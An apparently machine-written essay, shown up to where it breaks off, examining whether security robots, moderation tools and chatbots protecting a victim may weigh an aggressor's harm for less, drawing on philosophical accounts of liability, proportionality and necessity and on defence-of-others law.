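# Should AI systems weigh people differently when protecting one person from another?

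## The question and the terms it needs

Some AI systems protect one person by restraining or disadvantaging another. Security robots patrol offices and apartment blocks, moderation software removes one user's posts for threatening another, and chatbot companies sometimes report a user to the police. Any such system relies on a ranking of harms to different people, even if nobody wrote it down. The question is whether harm to the person who makes a threat may count for less in that ranking than harm to the person who faces it. Philosophers have argued over the same question about human defenders for decades, and the law answers a version of it through the doctrine of defence of others, which justifies force that protects a third person.

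### The lobby case

Suppose a security robot in the lobby of an office building sees A hitting B, who has done nothing to justify it. The robot can call for help, step between them, or hold A until somebody arrives. If it does nothing, B will suffer 10 units of harm. Holding A prevents that harm but causes A 5 units of harm, in bruises, fright and lost liberty. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a scale for comparing a black eye with ten minutes' detention. They are used here to show how different rules treat the same facts.

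A is the aggressor, meaning a person who poses an unjust threat to another, physically or online. B is the victim. Anyone else the response might hurt, such as C, a receptionist, is a bystander. The robot can judge only from its cameras, so A is strictly an *apparent* aggressor. If A and B are actors rehearsing a fight and the robot holds A, that is a false positive, meaning the system has treated a harmless person as an aggressor. We assume for now that A really is an aggressor.

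The case is somewhat ahead of the machines now in use. *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) describes five-foot robots that move through office buildings at three miles an hour, looking for anything from broken fire alarms to suspicious activity. Around Atlanta, four-legged robots patrol some apartment complexes and building sites. *밤마다 아파트 순찰…사람 대신하는 '로봇 경비견'* (이, 2026) reports that when something looks wrong, a remote operator takes over the robot, speaks to whoever is present through its loudspeaker and can call the police. So far, physical intervention appears mostly in advertising. The Chinese firm Unitree has released a video of a humanoid "bodyguard" scaring off a man with a knife in a staged attack, but *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (Landymore, 2026) points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the robot was acting on its own, under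 remote control or from a script.

### Three reasons to treat A and B differently

A robot might treat the two people differently because of their race, social status or usefulness. Usefulness is the awkward case because it has had serious defenders. In 1793, William Godwin imagined a fire from which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid, and chose the archbishop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), he did so because thousands of readers would benefit from Fénelon's books, not because he thought the archbishop mattered more in himself. By the same reasoning, if A is a surgeon, an injury to A's hand also harms future patients, so the robot should hold A more carefully than it would hold a clerk. Critics doubt that this reasoning treats the chambermaid as an equal. The robot would also need to know the occupation of everyone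 in the lobby.

None of this applies to differences in how badly a blow hurts someone. If B has brittle bones, the same punch does B more harm, so the 10 becomes perhaps 14, but each unit of harm still counts as much as it did before.

The robot might instead go by the two people's conduct. A is hitting B, so a rule about attackers protects B. If B attacks A tomorrow, the same rule protects A. The rule treats attackers and victims very differently, but a system can still apply it impartially. Under the philosopher Brad Hooker's test, described in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an agent applies a rule impartially if partiality never leads it to depart from the distinctions the rule depends on. A robot that grabs violent couriers but leaves violent tenants alone fails this test, even if its rule about attackers is a good one.

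Who owns the machine may also matter, since A may own the building or B may have bought the robot as a bodyguard. Several philosophers argue that human defenders have an agent-relative prerogative, which is a permission to give extra weight to their own interests or to those of people close to them. If B fought back, B might count those 10 units as more than 10, and so might B's brother, but a passing stranger could not. The prerogative is contested even for humans, since it is hard to explain why it would not also let B trample an innocent receptionist on the way to the door. A further question is whether buying a machine creates anything like a brother's tie. Loyalty to the owner and judging people by their conduct both favor protecting the owner from an attacker, but they conflict when the owner is the attacker.

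Any of these reasons could explain an incident log entry that reads "held A, protected B". To find out which one does, someone has to change one fact at a time: who strikes, who owns the robot, or what the two people look like.

### What "weigh differently" can mean

Weight is how much a unit of harm to a given person counts when someone compares options. People who say that a robot should put B ahead of A can mean three different things, and much disagreement comes from confusing them.

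They may mean only that A comes off worse. If both people have a weight of 1, the robot still holds A, because the harm of 5 to A is less than the harm of 10 it prevents. The result depends on the sizes of the harms. If holding A would do A a harm of 15, a system with equal weights would leave A alone and try something else.

They may mean that each unit of harm to A counts for less. This is a discount, a reduction in the weight of harm to a person who has made themselves open to it. At a discount of one half, a hold that does A 15 units of harm counts as 7.5, and the robot goes ahead. The discount can also change who is harmed when there is a choice. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a victim who can stop a murderous attacker either by breaking the attacker's arm or in a way that breaks an innocent bystander's finger. He argues that the victim ought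 to break the arm, even though the broken finger is the smaller harm. In the lobby, the robot might have a similar choice between a hold that does A 5 units of harm and a manoeuvre that stops A harmlessly but does C 3 units. Equal weights favour hurting C. At half weight, the hold counts as 2.5, so the robot uses the hold on A.

A discount on an attacker's interests need not be total. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, which introduced the phrase "morally weighted harm" to the debate, imagines a defender who can either disarm an attacker, breaking a rib, with an 85 per cent chance of success, or shoot the attacker dead with a 90 per cent chance. If the attacker's interests counted for nothing against the defender's, the extra five percentage points would justify the killing. Lazar finds such an absolute discount implausible, which seems right.

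Or they may mean that A has lost a right. A right is a claim, so losing one changes what A can demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a culpable attacker has no standing to complain of proportionate defensive harm, no claim to compensation afterwards and no permission to fight back. Multiplying A's harm by one half implies none of this. Many writers discount A's harm on the ground that A has lost the right against it, but a lost right and a discount can each occur without the other. Some philosophers accept the lost right and explain the limits on defence without any discount, and a racist robot could give less weight to people who have lost no right.

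### Liability, lesser evil, necessity, proportionality, impartialism

A person is liable to defensive harm when, because of their own conduct, they lack their usual right against a harm that averts the threat. Philosophers disagree over whether liability requires blame, responsibility or only causation, but A is hitting B without excuse and so is liable on any of these views. The robot therefore does A no wrong by holding on. Liability differs from desert. On McMahan's account, a person might deserve harm that prevents nothing, but they are liable to harm only when somebody has to suffer and the harm is a means, or an unavoidable side effect, of preventing or putting right some other harm. Once A has stopped for good and is walking to the lift, squeezing A's arm protects nobody, so A is not liable to it, even if A deserves it.

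C, by contrast, has done nothing and keeps every right, so the robot needs a lesser-evil justification to knock C aside on its way to A. This kind of justification applies when harming someone who keeps the right not to be harmed prevents something much worse. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, warns against taking the label literally, because preventing a slightly greater evil is not enough. Harming C by 1 unit to spare B 10 might be justified, but harming C by 9 would not be, even though the total harm still falls. Because C's right survives, many people also think that someone owes C compensation.

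A response is necessary only if no less harmful one would protect the victim about as well. If stepping between A and B would end the attack just as surely, the robot may not hold A. Usually the gentler option works a little less well, and then the judgement depends on how much weight each person's harm gets. Suppose stepping in does 1 unit of harm to A and spares B 7 of the 10 units B faces, while holding A does 5 units and spares B all 10. Lazar compares such options by their margins, weighing the extra harm inflicted against the extra harm averted. Here the hold inflicts 4 more units to avert 3 more, so at equal weights it is unnecessary. If A's harm gets half the weight, the extra harm counts as 2 against a gain of 3, and the hold becomes necessary. A designer who writes "use the least harmful effective means" into a specification therefore still has to decide how to weight each person's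 harm.

Lazar also judges necessity by the evidence a reasonable agent would have. A button that would have raised a barrier between attacker and defender does not make the defender's force unnecessary if the defender had no way of knowing about it. Likewise, a guard dozing behind a door that no sensor covers does not count against the robot in the lobby.

Proportionality is the requirement that the harm done is not excessive for the harm averted. People often confuse it with necessity. According to McMahan, necessity compares a defensive act with other ways of stopping the threat, while proportionality compares it with doing nothing. An act can therefore be the only one that works and still be wrong. If the only way to stop someone from pinching you viciously is to kill them, you have to put up with the pinch. Likewise, if the robot could save B from a slap only by breaking A's spine, it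 would have to allow the slap.

How much harm is excessive depends on who suffers it. Narrow proportionality applies to liable people and limits harm to the most that their conduct has made them liable to suffer. Wide proportionality applies to everyone else and limits harm to the most that a lesser-evil justification can cover. The narrow limit can exceed the harm averted. In McMahan's example, a defender may kill a torturer if nothing else will stop the torture, although death is the greater harm. So a hold that inflicted 15 units of harm on A to spare B 10 might be proportionate, while inflicting the same 15 units on C could not be. Both limits can also apply to harm done to one person. If A is liable to only 4 of the 5 units that the hold inflicts, the fifth needs a lesser-evil justification, which the danger to B would probably provide.

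Impartialism is the view that no one's interests count for more merely because of who the person is. It forbids the robot to favour A for being a director of the company, but it does not require the robot to do the same thing to A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treatment as an equal: a court that jailed every defendant for a year, guilty or innocent, would give them equal treatment without treating them as equals. A robot that held both A and B would make the same mistake.

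Impartialists disagree about whether to discount an attacker's interests. Strict consequentialism judges acts by their results and counts everyone's interests the same, so A's 5 units count in full and A's guilt matters only through its effects. Others think a discount for attackers is impartial enough because it applies to anyone who attacks. Both camps would restrain A in the basic case, but they disagree when stopping A would hurt A more than A is hurting B.

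### Where the question comes up, and in what order

Physical security covers robots, cameras and drones that can warn, block or hold someone. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* describes drones that carry pepper spray into school corridors. In content moderation, software hides posts or closes accounts to protect other users, and the aggressor loses speech and access.

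The remaining setting is an assistant that learns of a threat, typically a chatbot whose user reveals a plan to hurt somebody. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations, trained staff who review them, and a notice to the police where there is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Here A's 5 units might be a visit from armed officers, and B may be a stranger who never hears of it. Staying silent can have consequences too. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has sued OpenAI for failing to tell the authorities about the shooter's chats.

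In all these settings, a designer, regulator or reviewer faces much the same decisions. The order of those decisions matters, because a careful limit on force does little to help someone the system has mistaken for the attacker.

1. What may change a person's weight: only conduct, or also identity and ownership?
2. What does the law let a human defender do in the robot's place, and can a machine qualify for the same defence?
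3. How does the system establish that A is the aggressor, and how sure must it be before it acts?
4. How much may it do to A, by force in a lobby or by restrictions online?
5. What changes if A or B owns the machine, uses it or pays for it?
6. Who sets the priorities, and by what procedure?
7. How can an outsider test whether the system follows them?

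## Whether an aggressor's interests should count for less

Suppose the robot in the lobby has two equally good ways to save B from 10 units of harm. It can hold A, which does A 5 units of harm, or it can get between A and B by shoving C, the receptionist, out of the way, which does C 2 units of harm and A none. Most people would want it to hold A, even though that does more harm. Defending this choice requires explaining why 5 units of harm to A count for less than 2 units to C. Philosophers have offered several explanations, which have the same implications for an ordinary attacker but different ones for children, people in psychosis and people who attack by mistake.

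### Equal counting

Some philosophers deny that harm to an aggressor counts for less. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill credits Jeremy Bentham with the dictum that everybody is to count for one and nobody for more than one. Henry Sidgwick holds in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's, unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* (1979) rests on a principle of equal consideration, which holds that an interest counts the same whoever has it.

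A's guilt can still matter through its effects. Letting attackers go may encourage others, and someone who has just hit B is probably more likely than C to hurt someone next week. If holding A has a better than 30 per cent chance of preventing another attack as bad as this one, it saves more than 3 further units. Its net cost then falls below 2, and the robot in the lobby should hold A after all.

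The problem is that the choice now depends entirely on the forecast. If A is flying home tonight and nobody will ever hear about the incident, equal counting favors shoving C. It also gives weight to any pleasure A takes in hitting B. *Justifying Harm* (Rodin, 2011) adds a case in which somebody is about to cancel a bank order to Oxfam, and several destitute people will die as a result. If only the size and likelihood of harms mattered, killing the donor to prevent this could be the lesser evil, which hardly anyone believes.

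Utilitarians can reply by applying the calculation to general rules instead of single acts. People who work out the consequences afresh each time make mistakes and favour themselves, so a simple rule that favours victims and bystanders over attackers may do more good overall. The reply suits machines rather well, because a designer sets a policy for thousands of incidents at once. But it makes the discount on attackers' interests depend on evidence about deterrence and repeat attacks. If attackers ignored what lobby robots do and rarely attacked twice, utilitarians would have to drop the discount.

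### Adjusting for desert

Other consequentialists build the discount into the value of outcomes. Fred Feldman, in *Adjusting Utility for Justice* (1995), proposes that a pain is less bad, and perhaps sometimes not bad at all, when the sufferer deserves it. In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), Shelly Kagan develops a theory in which an outcome's value depends partly on how closely each person's well-being matches what they deserve. The robot could then still choose the best outcome, but it would count A's 5 units as perhaps 1 or 2.

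But desert usually depends on a person's whole life, and attackers are not always worse people than their victims. A may be a devoted nurse who has lost her temper, and B may have spent thirty years swindling pensioners. A theory that adjusts every harm for desert might count B's 10 for less than A's 5, which would imply that the robot should not intervene. Feldman's or Kagan's followers could answer that only what A deserves for this attack should matter. Even so, if A's suffering is good in itself, a painful hold may be better than a painless one that works just as well, whereas the necessity requirement favors the less harmful of two equally effective options.

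Some philosophers still appeal to desert in this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites William Bell's *Defensive Desert* (2026) for the idea that giving aggressors what they deserve might justify resistance that has no hope of success. The idea seems unpromising for a robot. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) argues that a police robot should try to prevent immediate harm and leave past wrongs to the courts, because the robot cannot find out who committed them.

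### How a person loses the right

Most writers on self-defence explain the choice between A and C by saying that A has lost a right that C keeps. They disagree over what a person has to do to lose it.

In 1981 Phillip Montague suggested that when one person is the reason somebody must be harmed, it is fairer for that person to suffer the harm than for anyone else. Many others have since developed this idea. In the lobby, either A or B will be hurt, only because A chose to hit B, so on this view it should be A.

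McMahan and Michael Otsuka base the responsibility account on this kind of fairness. According to Quong's summary of McMahan's version in *Proportionality in Defensive Harm* (2013), people become liable by voluntarily doing something that they could reasonably foresee might lead to impermissible harm to an innocent person. They need not be to blame. A driver who looks after the car, drives carefully and still skids towards a pedestrian is liable, because the driver knew that driving carries some risk and chose to drive. McMahan exempts a caller whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb, since the caller had no reason to think that a call might kill. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the two cases differ only in degree. A rigged phone is possible but far less likely than a skid, so a small difference in foreseeability determines whom a defender may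 kill.

Kimberly Ferzan's culpability account spares both the driver and the caller, because it applies only to people who are to blame. Critics reply that it leaves victims too little protection, since a blameless person can be just as dangerous. The account does better with people who try to do harm and fail. Suppose five riflemen are about to wrongly execute a prisoner. Only one has live rounds, and none of them knows which. If shooting any one of them would scare off the rest, shooting a man with blanks seems no harder to justify than shooting the man with bullets, even though the man with blanks endangers nobody.

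On Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account, A is liable because A will otherwise violate B's right not to be harmed, whether or not A chose to threaten B or is to blame for it. Her account covers Robert Nozick's case in which the wind blows a person down a well, towards somebody trapped at the bottom with a ray gun. The falling person has no right to crush the one below, so the one below may fire. Several philosophers objected that a falling stone has no such right either, yet stones do not violate rights. Thomson's defenders can reply that only moral agents have duties, and that people sometimes fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone forgets a lunch they promised to attend.

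A person who innocently blocks the only way out of a fire is a harder case for Thomson. Someone who blocks it maliciously is plainly liable to be harmed. If agency makes no difference, the innocent person must be liable too, yet Thomson thinks it wrong to harm that person. In the lobby, this might be a visitor who has frozen in the doorway.

On Quong's moral-status account, people become liable when they are responsible for a threat and act as if the victim lacked a right that the victim in fact has. This excludes the careful driver, since nobody has a right that others refrain from prudent driving, but includes a homeowner who shoots at a harmless visitor he has mistaken for a murderer. Lang (2022), in *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account*, stresses that such an attacker may be entirely blameless and still be liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David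 Clark argued in 2026 that the account is too narrow, because people can also become liable by mistaking whether they are endangering anyone at all, or by wrongly believing that harming someone is the lesser evil. Neither mistake involves denying anybody's rights. Clark adds that the best reading of acting "as if" someone has no rights leads back to Thomson's account.

All four accounts assume that a liable person threatens to wrong somebody. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) rejects that assumption and holds that people are liable only if they would be acting impermissibly, all things considered. The difference matters when the victim has no right against being harmed. If A were kicking a dog in the lobby, A could be liable even if animals have no rights. A could also be liable if A were seriously injuring someone who had consented to it.

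### Is the discount impartial?

Someone who counts everyone equally may see these theories as elaborate excuses for taking sides, since A's bruise hurts as much as C's. The fact that the rule about attackers is general doesn't answer this objection, because "discount anyone with red hair" is a general rule too.

The reply to the charge of partiality has to be that conduct is a better reason than hair colour for discounting someone's interests, and the fairness argument explains why. A could have avoided all the harm by not hitting B, while B and C had no such choice. Everyone starts with the same weight and loses any of it only through their own actions. This seems a good answer, but only theories that tie the loss of weight to choice can use it. The person falling down the well chose nothing, so discounting her interests would penalise her for being blown in by the wind.

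Liability also protects equality in a way that equal counting does not. Rodin imagines a villain who is a famous surgeon, whom five other innocent people need to survive. Their need does not affect whether the surgeon is liable to defensive killing, although killing the surgeon would not be the lesser evil. Under strict equal counting, the surgeon could attack people more safely than a clerk could. Each side can therefore accuse the other of treating people unequally.

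Those who would count an aggressor's interests equally have a better objection, based on luck. Two drivers take the same small risk with the same care, but one skids, and only that one becomes liable. Lazar points out that pedestrians also know that walking near traffic is risky, so it might be fairer to toss a coin. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers with the example of a driver passing through a poor village where cars rarely come. A villager out for a walk runs almost no foreseeable risk, while the driver imposes a larger one, so the driver is responsible. This answer works for the village but doesn't settle the case of a busy city street. Luck has little to do with the case of A, who meant to hit B.

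Another test is to ask which rule people would accept if they did not know whether they would be A, B or C. John Rawls used this device, which he called the original position, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The economist John Harsanyi had earlier argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the rule that gives the highest average welfare, which means counting everyone's interests equally. But they would also know that they could usually avoid being the aggressor by choosing not to attack anyone, while they could not be sure of avoiding B's or C's position. That is a reason to let the harm fall on attackers, unless they cannot help attacking.

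Leben uses the same device to reach a different rule for robots. The robot should choose the action that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible, and break ties by comparing the next worst-off. In Leben's example, a police robot can do nothing, which leaves the victim at −70. It can also restrain the criminal, who ends up at −10, or kill the criminal, who ends up at −99. It restrains the criminal, because then nobody falls below −10. Under this rule, what the criminal would have gained from the crime makes no difference, and the robot may not leave the criminal worse off than the victim would have been.

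That example has no bystander. In the lobby, the worst-off person ends up at −5 if the robot holds A and at −2 if it shoves C, so the rule requires it to shove C, exactly as equal counting does. The rule would also forbid killing a torturer whenever death was worse than the torture, where McMahan would allow a defender to kill. Leben's rule is attractive as a limit on force, but it doesn't take into account that A started the fight.

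### How large a discount?

In the discount model, weighting A's harm at one half would not protect C here, because holding A would still count as 2.5 against 2 for shoving C. At a weight of 0.25, the hold counts as 1.25, so the robot holds A, as it would at any weight below 0.4. At 0.25, the robot would do up to 8 units of harm to A rather than shove C.

There must be a limit to how far an aggressor's interests can be discounted. In a case McMahan calls Kill or Bruise, a victim can stop a murderer either by killing him or in a way that gives a bystander a painful bruise. It seems clear that she should bruise the bystander. If death is 1,000 units of harm and the bruise is 1, the murderer's interests must count for more than 0.001 times as much as the bystander's. International law has gone lower than that, giving harm to enemy soldiers no weight in one kind of decision. *Necessity in Self-Defense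 and War* notes in a footnote that, under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, commanders choosing between objectives of similar military advantage must pick the one that does least harm to civilians.

McMahan reaches a verdict without a fixed weight. He treats the less harmful option as the default, then asks whether inflicting the greater harm would be a proportionate way to avoid the lesser one. In the lobby case, the question would be whether doing 5 units of harm to A is a proportionate way to spare C 2 units. McMahan sees a difficulty with comparing options in pairs. The first may be better than the second, and the second better than the third, without the first being better than the third. Weighted totals cannot produce this pattern, so if moral comparisons do behave this way, a robot with a fixed weight will sometimes choose wrongly, and the error won't be detectable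 from its totals.

Another of McMahan's examples is harder to reconcile with a weight of 0.25. Ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99 per cent chance of saving everyone, or kill one attacker and two bystanders and save everyone for certain. McMahan thinks the rescuer should kill the ten. The expected deaths are ten attackers and one victim under the first option, and one attacker and two bystanders under the second. At a weight of 0.25, the totals are 3.5 and 2.25, so under the model, the rescuer should choose the option that kills the bystanders. To get McMahan's answer, the weight has to be below one ninth, or killing a bystander has to count for more than failing to save a victim. If it counts double, the second total rises to 4.25, and a weight of 0.25 gives McMahan's answer. A designer who wants McMahan's verdicts therefore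 probably needs at least two settings, one for liability and one for the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Rodin lists fourteen factors that affect how much harm a person is liable to, including intention and existing duties of care.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the discount should shrink when an attacker has an excuse. McMahan, Rodin and Bazargan think it should. Quong thinks the limit on force depends on how stringent a right the attacker threatens. He compares two muggers who threaten exactly the same violence, one with no excuse and one partly excused because others mildly coerced him. It seems odd that some amount of force would be proportionate against the first and excessive against the second. Quong's view would be easier for a robot to apply, because a raised fist is easier to see than coercion.

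Some philosophers don't discount an aggressor's interests. Quong and Joanna Mary Firth argue that even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right against serious harm when others can avoid inflicting it without much burden to themselves. This right explains why unnecessary force wrongs A. But when A's interests are weighed against C's, the robot would still need a reason to prefer the hold, and on this approach that reason has to come from the difference between A's rights and C's.

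### Many aggressors and one victim

Suppose a gang attacks B, and stopping each attacker would harm that attacker as much as the attack would harm B. If the robot counts everyone's harm equally, the harms balance at one attacker, and it has to leave B undefended against two. If it gives harm to attackers a weight of 0.25, the harms balance at four. If attackers have forfeited all protection, so that harm to them counts for nothing, the robot may defend B against any number of them.

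Counting everyone's interests equally gives a bad result here, because a lone attacker could bring an accomplice and the robot would no longer defend the victim. But many people are also troubled by having no limit on how many attackers may be harmed to protect one victim, especially if the attackers are frightened teenagers or conscripts. Frances Kamm accepts having no limit. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a defender should compare the wrong to be avoided with what must be done to each wrongdoer "one at a time", and that if no single comparison is disproportionate, neither is the whole.

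McMahan discusses a case in which 500 soldiers hold ten innocent people prisoner. It seems wrong to kill all 500 to free the ten. He explains this by arguing that each soldier is responsible for only a share of the wrong. If they share it equally, each is responsible for a fiftieth of one person's imprisonment, which is too little to make anyone liable to be killed. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts against this explanation. A killer holds a victim down in a bath while 110 helpers pour in a litre of water each, and 100 litres are enough to drown the victim. No single helper makes a difference, but the victim may apparently kill one of them to escape.

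Rodin therefore thinks that all 500 guards are liable but that killing them all is still wrong. He judges liability separately for each attacker, but a lesser-evil judgement involves adding the harms together. Even though the death of a liable person counts for less, 500 such deaths can outweigh the good of freeing ten people. Rodin also notes that McMahan says in one place that harms to liable people do not count in proportionality, and in another that they are never merely neutral, which is the claim that allows a limit on such harms.

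These verdicts can fit together, at least on rough numbers. If each prisoner's captivity is half as bad as a death, freeing the ten is worth as much as preventing five deaths, and killing the guards is wrong at any weight above 0.01. McMahan's case of the ten attackers and two bystanders required a weight below 0.11, if doing and allowing count the same. A weight of 0.05 would fit both cases, as well as Kill or Bruise and the lobby, and would let the robot stop up to twenty attackers for one victim. Different guesses about captivity would give a different range.

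McMahan has since tried other explanations, including that killing liable people leaves a "residual injustice" and that a separate proportionality constraint applies to groups. Patrick Tomlin's view, in his 2025 book on proportionality, is closer to Rodin's, since he argues that the badness of killing can outweigh a liability justification. Bazargan's solution works best for attackers who are only partly responsible. Suppose stopping each of them does 10 units of harm and each is liable to 8. The other 2 units need a lesser-evil justification, and these remainders add up. With five attackers they reach 10, which is all that B stands to lose. A lesser-evil justification requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm done, so the robot would have to stop before the fifth attacker. Fully responsible attackers leave no remainder, so Kamm's answer can still apply to them.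 This division seems right, since the worry about numbers is greatest when the attackers are only partly responsible.

A robot cannot judge each attacker in isolation. Tomlin describes a victim facing two independent attackers, where disabling either one will scare off the other. Disabling the first does 10 units of harm and disabling the second does 20. Each harm may be proportionate on its own, but the victim should disable only the first attacker. Harms to several victims also add up. Rodin thinks it might be proportionate to kill somebody who was about to break enough people's arms, though it would be disproportionate to kill to prevent one broken arm. He hesitates to add up trivial harms, because then a person whose noise annoyed millions might become liable to something terrible.

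### Children, psychosis and honest mistakes

In the cases so far, A knew what A was doing. Suppose instead that A is a small child swinging a hammer, a man in psychosis who takes B for a demon, or a visitor who reasonably but wrongly believes that B is about to kill someone. The positions then have different implications, as follows.

| Position | Small child | Psychotic aggressor | Honest mistake |
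|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight |
| Adjusting for desert | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight |
| Causal account | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Responsibility account | Not liable | Not liable | Liable, perhaps to less |
| Culpability account | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Moral-status account | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if the mistake is about the victim's rights |
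| Leben's rule | Same limit as for anyone | Same limit as for anyone | Same limit as for anyone |
| Never harm | No harm allowed | No harm allowed | No harm allowed |

Otsuka's conditions for responsibility are a sound mind, control over one's actions and awareness of the danger. A small child is usually unaware of the danger, and a person in severe psychosis is usually not of sound mind, though someone who is mentally ill can still be partly responsible. Bazargan considers attackers minimally responsible if an impairment makes it prohibitively difficult, but not impossible, for them to recognise what morality requires and act on it.

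According to Otsuka, an aggressor who is not responsible has the same moral status as a bystander. If A is in psychosis in the lobby case, then his 5 units of harm and C's 2 both count fully. The awkward result is that the robot should shove C, the receptionist, rather than hold A, who is hitting B. If holding A is the only option, it needs a lesser-evil justification, and sparing B 10 units by imposing 5 on A may or may not be enough. If the robot could save B's life only by killing A, that justification fails, because one innocent death is not much worse than another. Human victims might appeal to a prerogative to favour their own lives, but the robot can't, because it has no life to favour.

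Thomson's account avoids all this, but it makes people liable for what they cannot help. A small tie-break in C's favour might be more acceptable. In an otherwise close call, the robot could prefer to hold the person causing the danger, without treating that person's pain as worth a quarter of anyone else's. This preference might justify the hold at 3 against 2, which is close, but not at 5 against 2.

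Even people who agree about the child disagree about the honest attacker. Ferzan objects to the idea that such attackers gamble and must bear the consequences when they lose, because a homeowner who does not shoot is also gambling, with her own life. Bazargan replies that risking one's own life is different from risking someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which a parent's evidence indicates that the stranger at the door has come to kill her child. Gambles are usually optional, but this parent seems to have a duty to shoot, and it is hard to see why she should lose her right to life for doing so.

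Bazargan uses the case of an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin for bandages to answer the objection that holding a blameless person liable at all is unfair. The walker does nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the window and the supplies, because making the owner pay would be more unfair. Bazargan concludes that honest attackers are liable to some harm, in proportion to their responsibility, but not to death. Killing one may still be permissible, because the harm beyond the attacker's liability can be the lesser evil.

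A partial excuse of this kind can change whom the robot harms. Suppose A attacks by honest mistake and is liable to only 3 of the 5 units of harm the hold inflicts. At a weight of 0.25, those 3 count as 0.75 and the other 2 count in full, for a total of 2.75. That is more than C's 2, so the robot shoves C. McMahan is unsure about a similar case, where the extra harm could fall either on a partly responsible person or on someone wholly innocent. Many people would rather it fell on the partly responsible person, just as they would rather a court gave a guilty person extra punishment than gave the same amount to an innocent one. If they are right, the 2 units beyond A's liability should also be discounted somewhat.

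Sometimes a person causes others to mistake them for an attacker. In *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, Clark (2025) discusses bluffers with unloaded guns and would-be killers whose guns have jammed, and argues that a right can survive without its usual benefits. A bluffer who points an empty gun at B keeps the right against harm but loses those benefits, including the claim to a third party's protection. If Clark is right, a security robot that knew the gun was empty would not owe the bluffer any defence against B's reaction. The philosopher Bolinger argues that some reasonable mistakes by defenders do not violate the apparent aggressor's rights, provided that people share the risk of such mistakes fairly.

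### A machine that never harms anyone

A designer could refuse to weigh A against anyone and build a robot that never harms people, including aggressors. The best-known version of this rule is Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In the lobby the law contradicts itself, because holding A breaks the first half and standing by breaks the second. Leben makes the same objection about any situation in which every option, including doing nothing, leads to harm. The ban is coherent only if it applies to what the robot does and not to what it allows.

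The case for such a ban is stronger for machines than for people. A human guard who may not hurt A risks being hurt instead, while a robot risks only damage that can be repaired. It can stand in front of B and take the blows, or follow A around with its lights flashing, until its battery runs out. Firth and Quong's humanitarian right also supports the ban, because a machine can often avoid hurting an attacker with very little loss. The ban would also prevent injuries to harmless people whom a robot mistook for attackers.

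But a ban is also an extreme way of weighing people. It puts avoiding 1 unit of harm by the robot to A ahead of preventing 10 units of harm by A to B, or even B's death. The usual defence is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. That is plausible, and a good reason to treat C carefully, but the distinction would need enormous weight to justify sparing a culpable attacker a bruise while the victim dies. Thomson, McMahan, Ferzan and Quong would all allow the robot to hold a culpable A.

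The ban also depends on what counts as harm. Locking a door in front of A takes away some of A's liberty, and a siren may terrify a person in psychosis. Almost any action carries some chance of injury, so Leben warns that a robot without a threshold for likely harm could not do even basic tasks. A narrower rule against bodily injury is easier to follow and lets the robot block, warn and call for help. But it would forbid the hold in the lobby if the hold bruises A, and it would leave B unprotected whenever blocking failed. If the robot then called the police, the officers would probably have to use force on A themselves.

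## What the law allows a defender to do, and whether a machine can qualify

A passer-by who pulled A off B in the lobby would be committing an assault on A unless the rule called defence of others justified it. According to *Defense of Others* (1995), a survey of American statutes, the common law at first let people use deadly force only to defend their own families and households. William Blackstone explained this by counting a man's wife, child, parent and servant among his acquired rights of property. American courts and legislatures later extended the defence to strangers. They all assumed the defender would be human, and a robot fits some of their conditions much better than others.

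### Threat, imminence and necessity

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 and many states have copied, covers defence of others in section 3.05. The defender would have to be entitled to use the same force to protect himself from the same injury. The person under attack must be entitled to use that force if the facts are as the defender believes them to be. The defender must also believe that stepping in is necessary. Most of the detail comes from the self-defence rules in section 3.04.

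A robot has trouble meeting the first condition because no law gives it a right to protect itself. The Hawaii State Legislature's equivalent statute, *Use of force for the protection of other persons*, omits that condition. The commentary's reason is that a frail person may need protection from something the defender could have withstood, but the omission also removes the difficulty for robots.

The force that the defender resists must be unlawful, but the person using it need not be to blame. Under the Model Penal Code, unlawful force includes force by someone who would escape conviction because of youth or mental illness. According to *Die Notwehr (Teil 1)* (Hefendehl 2024), lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, most German lawyers read section 32 of their Criminal Code the same way. So the child with the hammer and the man in psychosis are aggressors in law, as they are on Thomson's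 causal account. An epileptic fit is not an attack because it is not an action, and the same is presumably true of falling down a well. Most German lawyers also do not see an unlawful attack when a driver obeys every traffic rule and is still about to hit someone, though McMahan would hold that driver liable. People in the driver's path can defend themselves only under a stricter rule that balances the harms.

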